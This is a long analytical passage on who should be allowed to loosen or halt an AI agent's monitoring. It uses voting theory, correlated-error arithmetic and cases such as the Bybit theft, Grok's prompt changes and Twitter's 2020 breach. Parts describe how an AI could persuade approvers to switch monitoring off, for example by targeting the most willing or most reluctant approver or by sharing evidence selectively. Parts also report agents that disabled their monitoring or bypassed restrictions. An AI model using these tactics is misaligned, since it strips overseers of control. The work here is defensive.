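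Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, considers people who want different amounts of something, again using the example of cooling the planet with particles in the upper air. One country could afford to do this alone, so if nobody stops it, the country that wants the most cooling sets the amount. He calls this a "free-driver" problem, unlike free-riding, where everyone does too little.

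In Weitzman's model, each unit of cooling beyond what a nation prefers does it a harm of λ, and each unit short of that does it a harm of 1 − λ. Suppose a share s of the world's people want more cooling. A small increase reduces their harm by s × (1 − λ) per unit and adds (1 − s) × λ to everyone else's, so it lowers total harm only if s is greater than λ. Weitzman proves that total harm is lowest at the amount of cooling that survives a vote in which an increase needs a share λ of the votes and a decrease needs 1 − λ. If too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, λ is three quarters, so an increase needs three quarters of the votes and a decrease needs a quarter. He admits that the three-to-one ratio is somewhat arbitrary.

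A company could use such a vote to decide how much of an agent's activity may go unmonitored. On a panel of five, a three-quarters rule requires four votes for any further loosening. With the same three-to-one ratio, and half of all proposals harmful, the committee described above needs only three. The rules differ because Sah and Stiglitz treat a no vote as evidence that the change is harmful, which the other votes can outweigh, while Weitzman assumes it comes from someone the change will make worse off. The committee formula fits better if the approvers disagree about whether the agent is safe. Weitzman's rule is more suitable if they agree about the facts, but the security team would bear the damage and the service team would get the benefit.

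His result depends on everyone having the same λ and on harm rising linearly. He concedes that he can't give this a strong foundation, and that it is almost certainly naive to hope for binding votes among nations on such a matter. Inside a company, the problem of making votes binding largely disappears, because management can hold its staff to the outcome.

### Errors that approvers share

If one argument would mislead every approver, requiring more approvals doesn't help. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a misleading argument convinces everybody, and that people otherwise err independently. At V* = −2, the risk is 5.05 per cent if two named people must agree and 5.01 per cent if three out of five named people must. No voting rule can bring it below 5 per cent, even one that requires the whole staff to agree.

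Partly shared errors also change which rule is best. When errors are independent, requiring approval from three of five named people is safer than requiring it from two named people. If half of the variation in errors is common to everyone, the pair is safer, with a 0.4 per cent chance of approving a harmful change compared with 0.6 per cent for three of five. The majority rule depends on three people rarely making a mistake at once, and shared errors make that much more likely. Persuasion has a similar effect by making each person more likely to approve a harmful change. Even with independent errors, the pair is safer once each person's chance of approving one exceeds about 12 per cent.

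The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows how several signatures can amount to one check. On 21 February 2025, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's accounts. No single person at Bybit could carry out such a transfer, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report. Half an hour after Zhou approved it, the chief financial officer called to tell him the currency was gone. The FBI (2025) attributed the theft of about $1.5 billion to North Korea.

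The thieves had tampered with outside software that the executives used to view and approve transfers. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that the screen showed what looked like a legitimate transaction to the intended destination. Each executive's approval was sensible given what the screen displayed. A fourth or fifth signature would have added very little, because those signers would have seen the same false information.

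The signers could have checked the transaction's full details on a separate device, but they approved it without doing so, according to Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a company that helped trace the money, in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. In their defense, American Banker reports that Bybit and others described how difficult it can be to verify transactions by hand. If a check is so awkward that busy people skip it, the company in practice relies on one source of information, even if its procedure requires more.

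Bybit also used AI to look for suspicious withdrawals. Oded Vanunu, a security specialist at Check Point, told Communications of the ACM that such systems often look for unusual patterns, and that a transaction can appear normal if an attacker gains access through deception. The Wilson Center suggests measures that don't depend on the same screen, such as previewing where the money would really go and verifying the transaction outside the usual system. It also suggests delaying large withdrawals to give people time to notice a problem.

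Bybit's executives were deceived about what they were approving, whereas the engineers in the running example know what the change is but misjudge whether it is wise. Both errors can happen with an AI agent. If the agent writes both the change and the description on the approval screen, a change described as "reduce duplicate alerts" may stop the monitor from reporting deleted files. The approvers should see the actual change to the settings, taken directly from the system that will apply it.

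An honest AI summary can have much the same effect as a false screen. Suppose one summary in twenty omits the deciding fact, and anyone who relies on such a summary approves the change. If two named approvers both rely on the same summary, the risk of wrongly approving the change is at least 5 per cent. If one of them reads the original logs instead, and has the usual 2.3 per cent chance of misjudging, the risk falls to about 0.16 per cent. Adding ten approvers who read the same summary would help far less, because the risk would still be at least 5 per cent.

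The problem is worse if the approvers are copies of one AI. Five copies of a model with the same instructions and documents don't provide five independent judgements. Their answers may vary somewhat because language models generate text partly at random. A majority vote will remove some of that variation, but it won't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. If the model has a 2.3 per cent chance of wrongly approving a change and all five copies give the same answer, the risk of wrongful unanimous approval is still 2.3 per cent. With five independent judges, each with the same chance of error, it would be below one in a hundred million. Using different companies' models should help, but these are trained on much of the same text, so the company using them would need to test how often they make the same mistakes. If the agent that proposes the loosening runs on the same model as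 the reviewer, the reviewer may be especially likely to accept its arguments.

### Persuading a group

The approval rule determines whose estimate matters. When any one of forty people may act, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the truth. When any two of the forty must agree, it depends on the second-highest, which is on average about 1.75 above. When two named people must both agree, it depends on the lower of their two estimates, which is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the truth. When a majority of five named people must agree, it depends on the middle estimate, which is right on average.

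An AI that wanted the monitoring off would therefore need a different strategy under each rule. When any holder can act alone, it needs to convince only the most willing one. When two named people must both approve, it needs to persuade the more reluctant one. Making that person half a standard deviation more willing raises the risk from 0.05 to 0.25 per cent. The same shift in the other person has no effect on the risk, because the reluctant one must still agree.

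Li and Xu (2024), in *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, find the same result in a model where the proposer supplies the evidence. The proposer publicly chooses a test, sees the result privately and can misreport it. When several people must all consent, the proposer's problem reduces to persuading the person least likely to accept.

Their main result explains why detail from an interested proposer tells an approver so little. If several different results would all lead to a proposal, the proposer would always report the most convincing one, so a careful approver would learn nothing from which one was reported. The proposer therefore does no worse with a test that has only two results, propose or drop. The proposer can even benefit from learning less about the project, because that reduces the temptation to misreport. If both sides prefer safer changes but disagree about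 how safe a change must be, the best test for the proposer is a simple pass mark.

For the forty engineers, this suggests agreeing on a pass mark before anyone runs the test. The panel might agree to consider lighter monitoring if the agent completes two hundred trial tasks without touching a file outside its folder. It should get the result directly from the test system rather than rely on a fifteen-page analysis by the engineer whose repair is late or by the agent.

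The persuader may also choose whom to inform. In *Consensus Building*, Caillaud and Tirole study a sponsor who needs a qualified majority. They emphasise giving information selectively to key members, whose support then sways the others in a "persuasion cascade". An AI could show its best evidence privately to an approver whom her colleagues respect, then truthfully tell them that she agrees. Their votes would look independent but would repeat hers. Presenting the evidence to the whole panel makes this harder, because the approvers can see what the others received and challenge it.

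They also find that a sponsor benefits when the group's members are more alike. Similar people are easier to persuade together, which is consistent with the effect of correlated errors in the table. A panel of three engineers from the same team is therefore weaker than its size suggests, even if they are the three who know the agent best.

*Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) models a persuader who designs the evidence for voters who need different amounts of convincing. If the evidence for each voter can depend on what is at stake for all of them, the persuader gives the most demanding voters just enough to make them indifferent between yes and no. If each voter's evidence can depend only on her own stake, the persuader does best by splitting the group into rubber-stampers, voters who get partial information and voters who get full information. The most demanding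 voters get high-quality information.

In this second case, even rational voters can unanimously approve a proposal that only the demanding ones have examined, because the lenient ones sign without checking. A company therefore can't get five real checks just by requiring five signatures. Adding a lenient approver to a strict one may leave it with one check, while adding a second strict approver with different worries gives the persuader another person to convince.

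### How joint approval works in practice

The best-known example of requiring several people to agree is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. American rules require at least two authorised people to be present when anyone works with a weapon, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. In an underground missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

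Requiring several officers to agree before a nuclear launch guards well against one who goes mad, turns traitor or makes a slip. It doesn't provide a second opinion on whether launching is wise, because the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons and the officers check only that the order is genuine. A company can accidentally set up the same limited check. If a second engineer confirms only that a request to switch off the monitoring comes from a real colleague and has the right ticket number, the company is protected against impostors but not against sincere colleagues who are wrong.

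People often cite the Soviet submarine B-59 as a case where joint approval prevented a catastrophe. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow, and its crew was suffering from extreme heat and bad air. In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, and the political officer wanted to fire, but the rules also required the consent of Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, who happened to be on board and refused.

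The evidence for this is weaker than the popular version suggests. It rests heavily on the recollections of Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the submarine, published forty years later. Orlov said that Savitsky angrily ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, then calmed down and decided to surface after consulting the other two officers. He did not quite describe a formal vote that failed by two to one. Another submarine captain from the same mission doubted that Savitsky had come close to firing. Arkhipov himself placed the danger after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it. Officers also gave conflicting accounts of the orders for using the torpedo.

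We therefore can't tell from the B-59 incident whether a rule requiring three officers to agree prevented a nuclear attack. If Orlov is right, what mattered was that the captain consulted someone with enough standing to calm him. Arkhipov also endured the same heat and explosions as the other two officers and had no better information, which might have led all three to make the same mistake. For this reason, a company could choose an approver who isn't working on the urgent repair and doesn't report to the engineer who wants the change.

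Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argues that adding guards at nuclear facilities can make the facilities less secure. One reason is that each guard may be less careful, expecting somebody else to catch the problem. Another is that shared errors can defeat all the guards at once. The extra protection may also encourage people to take more risks.

Some loss of care seems tolerable. Two named people who err independently are safer than one careful person with a p of 2.3 per cent, unless p rises above about 15 per cent for each of them. The pair becomes more dangerous when their carelessness is connected. If the second approver signs whatever the first has signed, and the first relaxes to a p of 6.7 per cent because a second check follows, the pair is nearly three times as risky as one careful person.

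The venture capital experiment described earlier gives some support to Sagan's worry. Students voted yes more often when the team needed two votes, for 43 per cent of companies instead of 32. Two particular students voting independently at that higher rate would both approve a company only about 19 per cent of the time. The second vote would still reduce approvals, but by much less than if people stayed as careful as before. The students had little reason to defer to one another, but an engineer may have strong reasons to defer to a manager who has already signed.

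Sah and Stiglitz consider whether the rule affects how people vote. They show that, under plausible conditions, a member does better by following his own evidence than by voting against it, whatever the others do. But they compare only these two ways of voting. They leave out approving everything regardless of the evidence, as rubber-stampers do and as jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model sometimes do.

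Sah and Stiglitz also suggest that joint decisions produce a sense of powerlessness. More important decisions need more approvers, so each person's judgement counts for less. An approver who has refused three loosenings this month, and seen the other four members pass them all, may wonder why she should read the fourth proposal carefully. Recording her reasons for refusing, and returning to them if the change goes badly, would give her some reason to keep reading carefully.

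### Setting up the panel

For a company with enough staff, requiring approval from three of five named people is a good starting point for changes that it can reverse quickly. This rule loses only 3 per cent of good changes at V* = +1. If each person has an 80 per cent chance of being reachable at two in the morning, at least three of the five will be reachable 94 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for both members of a pair. Requiring two of three named people needs fewer staff and gives 90 per cent availability, but carries a somewhat higher risk.

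When a mistake would be very harmful, or the approvers are likely to share errors, the company should require more than a majority, perhaps four of the five. Requiring all five protects best against harmful changes but rejects more than half of the good ones at V* = +1, so it makes sense only when delaying or forgoing a good change would do much less harm than approving a bad one.

The rule needs to specify who replaces an absent member. If the proposer can pick any available colleague, a named panel will gradually turn into any two of forty, most often during the emergencies when people are least careful. A fixed list of substitutes, or a rota that nobody can rearrange for a particular proposal, avoids this. A refusal should also stay attached to the proposal, so that an engineer can't submit it again to the next shift as if it were new. (How a company can enforce these rules technically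 belongs to the next section.)

Each approver should write down a decision and the main reason for it before seeing anybody else's, so that the first yes doesn't become the second person's reason to agree. They can then discuss the change and vote again, with anyone who switches noting which fact or argument changed their mind. "I hadn't realised the backup would run first" is a good reason to switch. If the reason is "the others seemed confident", the discussion may just have spread one person's error. Keeping the first votes also makes it possible to see, over time, how often particular approvers make the same mistakes as each other.

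The approvers should also get their information from different places. One could read the monitor's original alarm log while another asks the people responsible for customers' data what the agent can access. At least one should decide without help from the AI that recommended the change, and preferably without help from any copy of it. Someone outside the panel could write the best case against loosening the safeguard. This takes time, so a company would probably reserve the full procedure for changes that could do lasting harm and require only separate written decisions for the rest.

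### Signs of rubber-stamping

A company can look for several patterns in its approval records:

- Approvals arrive faster than anybody could have read the proposal. Forty seconds is enough for a one-line change to a setting, but hardly for a new set of permissions.
- The second approver almost never disagrees with the first, particularly when the first is more senior.
- Proposers keep choosing the same colleague, if the rule lets them choose.
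- Different approvers give reasons in nearly the same words, which may have come from the proposal or from one AI's summary of it.
- Nobody asks a question or requests a change to a proposal before approving it.
- Approvers can't explain afterwards what the change allowed the agent to do.

None of these proves much by itself. A low refusal rate can mean that the proposals are good. If every change that reaches the second approver has a V* of +2, a careful person would approve fifty in a row about 32 per cent of the time. At a V* of +1, the chance falls to about one in 5,600, so an unbroken record would be very suspicious. The company therefore needs some idea of how good the proposals were to interpret the count.

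The company can test the second approver more directly by submitting a proposal it knows to be harmful and having the first approver, who is in on the test, approve it. A second approver who wrongly approves 2.3 per cent of harmful proposals has a 79 per cent chance of passing ten such tests in a row, while one who signs everything will fail the first.

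## Taking away the power to act alone

A panel's refusal does not prevent a change if the engineer who wanted it can still switch off the monitoring himself. If a company's written policy requires two people to approve such a change, but the software accepts the command from any one of forty accounts, each of the forty account holders can still make the change alone.

A written rule has the same weakness as the norms discussed earlier, because an AI that convinces an engineer that the monitoring must be switched off tonight has probably also convinced him that tonight is an exception to the rule. A technical limit doesn't depend on what he believes. If the software requires a second person's approval to switch off the monitoring, he can only ask for that approval.

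Suppose an AI makes one of the forty people completely certain that a harmful change is right, and one in four people who are that certain would break the rule. The risk is then 25 per cent. If the system instead requires approval from a named colleague who judges independently, the risk is 2.3 per cent, or 6.7 per cent if the AI has also shifted her judgement half a standard deviation towards approval.

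Whoever maintains a technical limit can probably remove it, so that person also has the power to act alone unless removing the limit takes two people.

### Finding everyone who can loosen a safeguard

The company should start from the monitor rather than from a staff list, which shows only who is supposed to have access. It needs to know which settings, programs and machines determine whether the monitor runs, which accounts can change each of them, and who can grant those permissions to themselves or others. An administrator who has never touched the monitor but could give himself access in a minute also counts as a holder of the power to change it.

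| Possible holder | How they could loosen the monitoring | How the company can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Change the settings, or create an account that can | Require a second administrator for both |
| On-call engineers | Use emergency access during a repair | Give access only to the person on duty, and end it automatically |
| Contractors | Use an account left over from an earlier project | End access when the contract ends |
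| Executives | Order somebody to switch the monitoring off | Send the order through the same approval as any other request |
| AI agents | Use the permissions of the engineer who started them | Give each agent its own account, without this permission |

Security specialists already keep similar lists of insiders, but some of their definitions are too narrow for this purpose. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses "insider" for a person or AI system that betrays an organisation's trust and may harm it as a result. An engineer who sincerely thinks the monitoring does more harm than good betrays nobody, so a search for insiders in this sense would miss him.

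In 2023 the British government's authority on personnel security adopted a wider definition of an insider, which covers "any person" who has, or previously had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. Martin and Mercer point out that this makes everyone an insider. The definition is a good starting point for a company listing who can loosen a safeguard, as long as the company adds its AI agents, which "any person" leaves out.

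The next step is to remove the power from everyone who doesn't need it. Suppose that, according to the company's logs, only seven of the forty have used the switch in the past year. Taking it away from the other thirty-three should cause little disruption, and it reduces the risk at V* = −2 from 60 to 15 per cent. But 15 per cent is still too high for a change that could let an agent delete customers' records.

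The company should then stop any of the remaining seven from changing the monitor's settings alone. The system that stores the settings should reject any change that hasn't been approved from two different accounts. Neither approver should be able to create the second account, edit the list of approvers or delete the record of what they did. If any two of the seven can approve a change, the risk falls to 1 per cent, but it rises to 7.5 per cent once an AI has moved everyone half a standard deviation towards approval. Naming specific approvers is therefore safer than letting any two people approve, even in a group this small.

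Finally, one person should try to switch off the monitoring without help, on a copy of the system where doing so can cause no harm. If the attempt succeeds, the inventory has missed something. A company that counts two holders but has overlooked eight more has a risk of 21 per cent instead of 4.5 per cent.

### How many holders a company can tolerate

If a company decides on the highest risk it will accept, c, it can turn the formula for the curse around to find the largest number of holders that keeps it within that limit:

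N ≤ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the company rounds the result down to a whole number. With a ceiling of 5 per cent and a p of 2.3 per cent, the result is 2.2, so the company can have two holders. If an AI has raised p to 6.7 per cent, the result is 0.7, so it can't have any.

| Highest acceptable risk | Holders allowed at p = 0.62% | At p = 2.3% | At p = 6.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
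| 1% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 10% | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 20% | 35 | 9 | 3 |

These limits apply to a single harmful proposal. If three come up in a year, one holder with a p of 2.3 per cent creates a 6.7 per cent risk over the three, so even one holder is too many if the company wants to keep the year's risk below 5 per cent.

A company rarely knows p well enough to justify more than one or two holders. Even after sixty test proposals without an error, p could still be nearly 5 per cent, in which case a 5 per cent ceiling on the combined risk allows only one holder. For a serious safeguard, the practical choice is therefore usually between one holder and none, and if the AI talks with the staff every day, that is a good reason to choose none.

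The 5 per cent ceiling is only an example. A company might accept 20 per cent for changes to a system prompt but only 1 per cent for copying a model's weights, which it may be unable to undo.

### Three changes to Grok in 2025

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin, who wrote that an employee had made the change because they thought it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out.

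On Babuschkin's account, this is very close to Bostrom and colleagues' model, since one well-meaning person overestimated the value of a change and nobody else had to agree. Other accounts make that less certain. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports that a former xAI engineer asked publicly whether people could really change the prompt without review, and another user replied that of course they couldn't. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), a review reportedly took place but missed the change.

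If no one reviewed the change, the employee could act alone, and xAI needed to require a second person's approval. If reviewers missed the change, xAI already had a second check of sorts, and the reviewers needed to read more carefully. Babuschkin said the system was working as it should because users could see the prompt. Publishing the prompt did help people notice the mistake, but only after Grok had started using the changed version.

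The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when somebody altered the prompt of the Grok account on X so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the modification unauthorised and said that somebody had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes.

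xAI promised to publish its prompts, to set up a team that would watch Grok's answers around the clock, and to add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". Of these, only the added checks would take away the power to act alone, because the other two help people notice a bad change after it has taken effect. The company didn't say who made the change or how they got round the review. It isn't clear, then, whether this person meant well, or whether xAI had been relying on a rule that its software didn't enforce.

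Less than two months later Grok's instructions changed again. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that on 7 July an update to other code that feeds into the chatbot had brought old instructions back into use. Grok produced antisemitic posts, and the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot on X.

This doesn't prove that xAI broke its promise, because somebody may have reviewed the update without realising what it would do. But anyone who could change that code could also change Grok's instructions, and requiring a second person's approval only for edits to the prompt file wouldn't have stopped them. The software developer Simon Willison also noticed that one of the instructions xAI blamed for the July posts was missing from its published prompt history. xAI updated that history by hand, and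 he suggested making it update automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

In July 2025, American legislators asked xAI which checks and measures it had enacted since May (U.S. Senate, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). This is a good question for any company that promises such checks. A convincing answer would describe what happens when an employee tries to change the prompt alone, and would preferably give the date of the last failed attempt.

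### Twitter's internal tools in 2020

On 15 July 2020, attackers phoned a small number of Twitter employees and tricked them into giving away their login details. The attackers used these to reach internal tools that could change users' account settings. They took over 45 accounts and posted from some of the best known, including those of Joe Biden, Bill Gates and Elon Musk.

*Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid* (Menn, Paul and Satter, 2020) reported, citing two former employees, that more than a thousand employees and contractors had access to these tools earlier that year. Twitter declined to comment on the figure and wouldn't say whether it had changed. But its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told investors that the company had fallen behind in its "restrictions on our internal tools" and in protecting staff against this kind of deception.

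Nobody at Twitter judged that handing over the accounts was a good idea, so this isn't an example of the unilateralist's curse in the strict sense. But the arithmetic is the same, because one person's failure was enough. If each of a thousand people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling for a phone call, an attacker who called them all would have a 63 per cent chance of success. With twenty people, the chance would be 2 per cent.

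Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) adds that some of the employees the attackers first targeted did not have permission to use the account tools. The attackers therefore had to find someone who did, and having a thousand possible targets made this easier. An AI looking for the engineer most willing to switch off the monitoring has the same advantage when many engineers can do so.

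After an employee briefly deleted Donald Trump's account, Twitter limited access to national leaders' accounts to a much smaller group of staff. Menn and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the attackers later took over Biden's account but not Trump's. This is only one comparison, and the attackers may not have tried very hard to get Trump's.

Security specialists interviewed about Twitter recommended much the same procedure as the one described above. Edward Amoroso, a former chief security officer of AT&T, said that Twitter should have divided up responsibilities, limited each person's access to their own, and required more than one person for the most sensitive changes. John Adams, a former Twitter engineer, wanted two people to approve changes to key settings on any account with more than 10,000 followers. Former employees said Twitter had become better at recording what its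 staff did. Such records help an investigation afterwards, but they prevent misuse only if an alarm or constant review leads someone to act in time.

### AI agents as holders

An AI agent can become a holder without anyone deciding that it should. If an engineer starts an agent under his own account, the agent can usually do whatever the account can, including switching off its own monitoring. The company then has more holders than staff with access, and possibly many more if the engineer runs several agents at once.

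In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) of Apollo Research describe how AI companies are delegating their research to agents. Apollo tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The researchers divide the delegated research into carrying out the work, reviewing it, and making decisions about it. Agents already do most of the work and much of the review. Delegation is least advanced in decision-making, and senior staff and safety committees still make the most consequential decisions. But the researchers think companies may soon let agents authorise some of these, such as weakening the oversight of other agents.

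Agents can loosen a safeguard without that formal authority if their permissions allow it. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents at OpenAI have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic has acknowledged "simple ways to disable monitoring". Some companies also use a second AI to block an agent's risky actions, and let users choose what it blocks and what exceptions it makes. Every user who can add an exception alone is a holder of that safeguard.

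Anthropic estimated that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. The company hasn't said how many of them could disable a monitor. If all of them could, and each independently had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of wrongly doing so on a given day, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one did so that day. Copies of the same model share many errors, so the true figure would probably be lower, but when one agent did make the mistake, hundreds might make it together.

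Watching agents closely doesn't make up for giving them this power. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Human attention is also scarce. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people read about fifty of them. Monitoring also works only while the monitor is on.

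Each agent should therefore have its own account, with only the permissions its task requires. Separate accounts also make it possible to withdraw an agent's access without locking out the engineer who started it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo for the American government, advises treating an AI model with access to sensitive systems much like a member of staff with a security clearance. An agency would define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model and have a procedure for revoking its authority quickly.

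A technical limit that stops an engineer may not stop a capable AI agent. Agents with strong hacking skills have already bypassed restrictions meant to contain them, so if approval requires only a password stored on the company's network, they may be able to get it. A second key that a person must physically press, on a device the agent can't control, is harder to bypass.

### What AI companies say about who must approve

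Pistillo and colleagues find it unclear which consequential decisions the leading AI companies have publicly promised to reserve for humans. Anthropic, for example, is considering a requirement for "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research, but hasn't said which decisions.

A promise of human approval is also weaker than a promise that two people must agree. If one person can approve an agent's proposal to reduce monitoring, that person can still loosen the safeguard alone, and the agent is the adviser most likely to influence the decision. The paper cites a trial in which AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. The trial didn't involve safeguards, but it suggests that human approval may add little protection if the person relies on the agent's account of the options.

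The researchers propose that companies disclose which decisions they reserve for people, and every case in which an agent made one of those decisions anyway. Companies would also plant flawed proposals among the real ones, like the test proposals described earlier, and report how often people override them. They note that American regulators already require something similar of clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose correct results they don't know. The override rate and the record of failures would provide evidence of whether companies follow the commitment they make by publishing the list.

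None of these statements shows how many people must agree before somebody copies a model's weights, changes a training environment or switches off a monitor. A company may keep some strict rules private, and its software may not enforce the rules it publishes. An outsider assessing a company could ask how many accounts, including agents' accounts, can do each of these things alone, and when somebody last tested this by trying to do them.

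### New risks from concentrating the power

If the company leaves the switch with one person, an AI or an attacker no longer has to find the most willing of forty. It can study what worries that person and ask him repeatedly. This is a weakness, but a single decider is still much safer than forty holders. An AI would have to move him by about 2.3 standard deviations before he became as likely to make the mistake as a group of forty people whom no AI had tried to persuade. Requiring a second named person to agree makes persuasion harder still, and limiting how often anyone may resubmit a request reduces the danger from repeated asking.

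Executives are harder to restrict. A chief executive who can order an administrator to bypass the panel is a holder, even without an account on the system. At V* = −2, a panel that needs three of five named people has a risk of about 0.01 per cent. If one executive can overrule it alone and judges no better than anyone else, the risk is about 2.3 per cent, two hundred times as high. Executives also hear about delays and unhappy customers more often than about alarms, which may make them more willing than the panel to loosen the safeguard.

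The company can require a second executive or a board member to approve any decision to overrule the panel, and have the system enforce this rule as it does for everyone else. An executive could still dismiss the people who refuse, or order a new system without the limit. Either would be slower and more visible than switching off a safeguard, so colleagues would have some time to object.

Someone with concentrated power can also abuse it or refuse to cooperate. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for the city of San Francisco, had legitimate administrative access to its fibre-optic network and denied others administrative control over parts of it. His case reached the Court of Appeal of California in 2013. A company that lets only one administrator change its monitoring could likewise find itself unable to repair the monitor or turn it back on. It should have at least two people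 who can restore access together, and should keep the record of changes where none of them can edit it.

A small group might also use its position for its own benefit, for instance by running its own agents unmonitored while everyone else's are monitored. Adding more holders wouldn't solve this, since the new ones could do the same. Letting people outside the group see every loosening and stop the agent without permission would help more (the next section covers the power to stop it).

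### Keeping approval fast enough to use

If approval takes three hours and the repair takes twenty minutes, engineers will look for a way around approval. They may share a password, ask for a permanent exception instead of a temporary one, or run the agent on a machine that the monitor doesn't cover. If ten of the forty know such a trick, the risk is back to 21 per cent, and the approval log will show no problem because these workarounds bypass it.

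The company can look for workarounds by comparing the record of when agents ran without monitoring with the record of when somebody approved it. Any unmonitored hour without an approval means that a person or an agent has found a way around the approval process. The company should also track how long approvals take at different times of day. If the panel answers in five minutes at noon but takes three hours at night, people will mostly bypass it at night.

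Some requests don't need to go to the panel. Engineers could have standing permission for narrower steps that don't leave the agent running unwatched, such as pausing it and finishing the repair by hand. The panel would then get fewer requests and could answer them faster.

In a real emergency, the company could let the engineer on duty loosen the safeguard alone, for perhaps an hour, with an immediate message to everyone else. Only one person holds the power at a time, so the risk for a single harmful proposal is 2.3 per cent, within a 5 per cent ceiling, as long as no AI has shifted the engineer's judgement. But if the same bad idea comes up on seven nights with seven different engineers on duty, the risk is 15 per cent, the same as if all seven had held the power at once. The panel should therefore review any emergency use the next morning, and the next engineer on duty should be able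 to see its decision.

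## Who may tighten a safeguard or speak out alone

A company that has restricted who may switch off an agent's monitoring must also decide who may stop the agent itself. If any of the forty may do so, the curse works in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides instead of the most optimistic. Suppose the agent is doing useful work and halting it has a value of −2. By the same arithmetic as for loosening, the chance that at least one of the forty halts it is 60 per cent.

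Bostrom and colleagues describe the blocking version as the same problem "with merely the sign reversed", and their principle of conformity covers it too. In one of their examples, from Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld promised to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but a single giantess refused. A modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. Some vetoes presumably serve the national interest, but others may reflect a sincere judgement about the common good. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, saying the resolution would impede peace talks.

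Davis (2020) applies the point to censorship in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*. If several people read a blog post before publication and any one of them can suppress it as dangerous, the most worried reader decides whether everyone else may see it. A commenter on Davis's essay replied that the readers could take a vote. Another noted that some vetoes can be bypassed, as when countries go ahead without the Security Council's approval. A company also has to decide whether others can bypass a halt to its agent, because the halt has little effect if any colleague can restart the agent a minute later.

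### Why stopping can need fewer people

In the model, mistaken stops and mistaken loosenings are equally likely, but one may do much more harm than the other. If a mistaken stop does little harm and is easy to reverse, a company can let a single person stop the agent but require several to agree before anyone loosens its safeguards.

Suppose the agent sorts old log files overnight. A mistaken stop costs $2,000 in lost work, and two reviewers check the records in the morning and restart the agent. Failing to stop the agent when it has gone wrong costs $500,000. The company is choosing between letting any of the forty people stop it and requiring two of three named people to agree.

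When a stop isn't needed and has a V* of −2, at least one of the forty will stop the agent 60 per cent of the time, at a cost of about $1,200 averaged over all such cases. The panel will almost never do so. When a stop is needed and has a V* of +1, at least one of the forty will almost certainly act, while the panel will fail to agree about 7 per cent of the time, at a cost of about $34,000 averaged in the same way. (V* is a relative measure, so the two situations can involve very different sums.) Letting anyone stop the agent is therefore cheaper unless unneeded stops are considered more than about 28 times as often as needed ones.

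That condition can fail even though each stop is cheap. If the staff consider an unneeded stop on 200 nights a year, they will make about 120 mistaken stops, which cost $240,000. The panel would then be cheaper unless the company needed more than about seven stops a year. Making restarts faster would help more than taking away the staff's power to stop the agent. If the reviewers could restart it within the hour, and a mistaken stop cost $200, letting anyone stop it would be worthwhile even if the company needed only one stop a year.

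Now suppose the agent is moving customers' payment records from one database to another, and stopping it halfway would leave some records in neither. A mistaken stop costs $300,000.

| What the agent is doing | Cost of a mistaken stop | Average cost per unneeded stop considered, if any of forty may stop it | Same, if two of a named three must agree | Average cost per needed stop, if two of a named three must agree |
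|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting log files | $2,000 | $1,200 | $3 | $34,000 |
| Moving payment records | $300,000 | $181,000 | $460 | $34,000 |

The panel is now the better choice unless needed stops are more than five times as common as unneeded ones. Pilots face a similar problem during take-off. They are trained to continue above a certain speed even if an engine fails, because the aircraft may no longer be able to stop before the runway ends.

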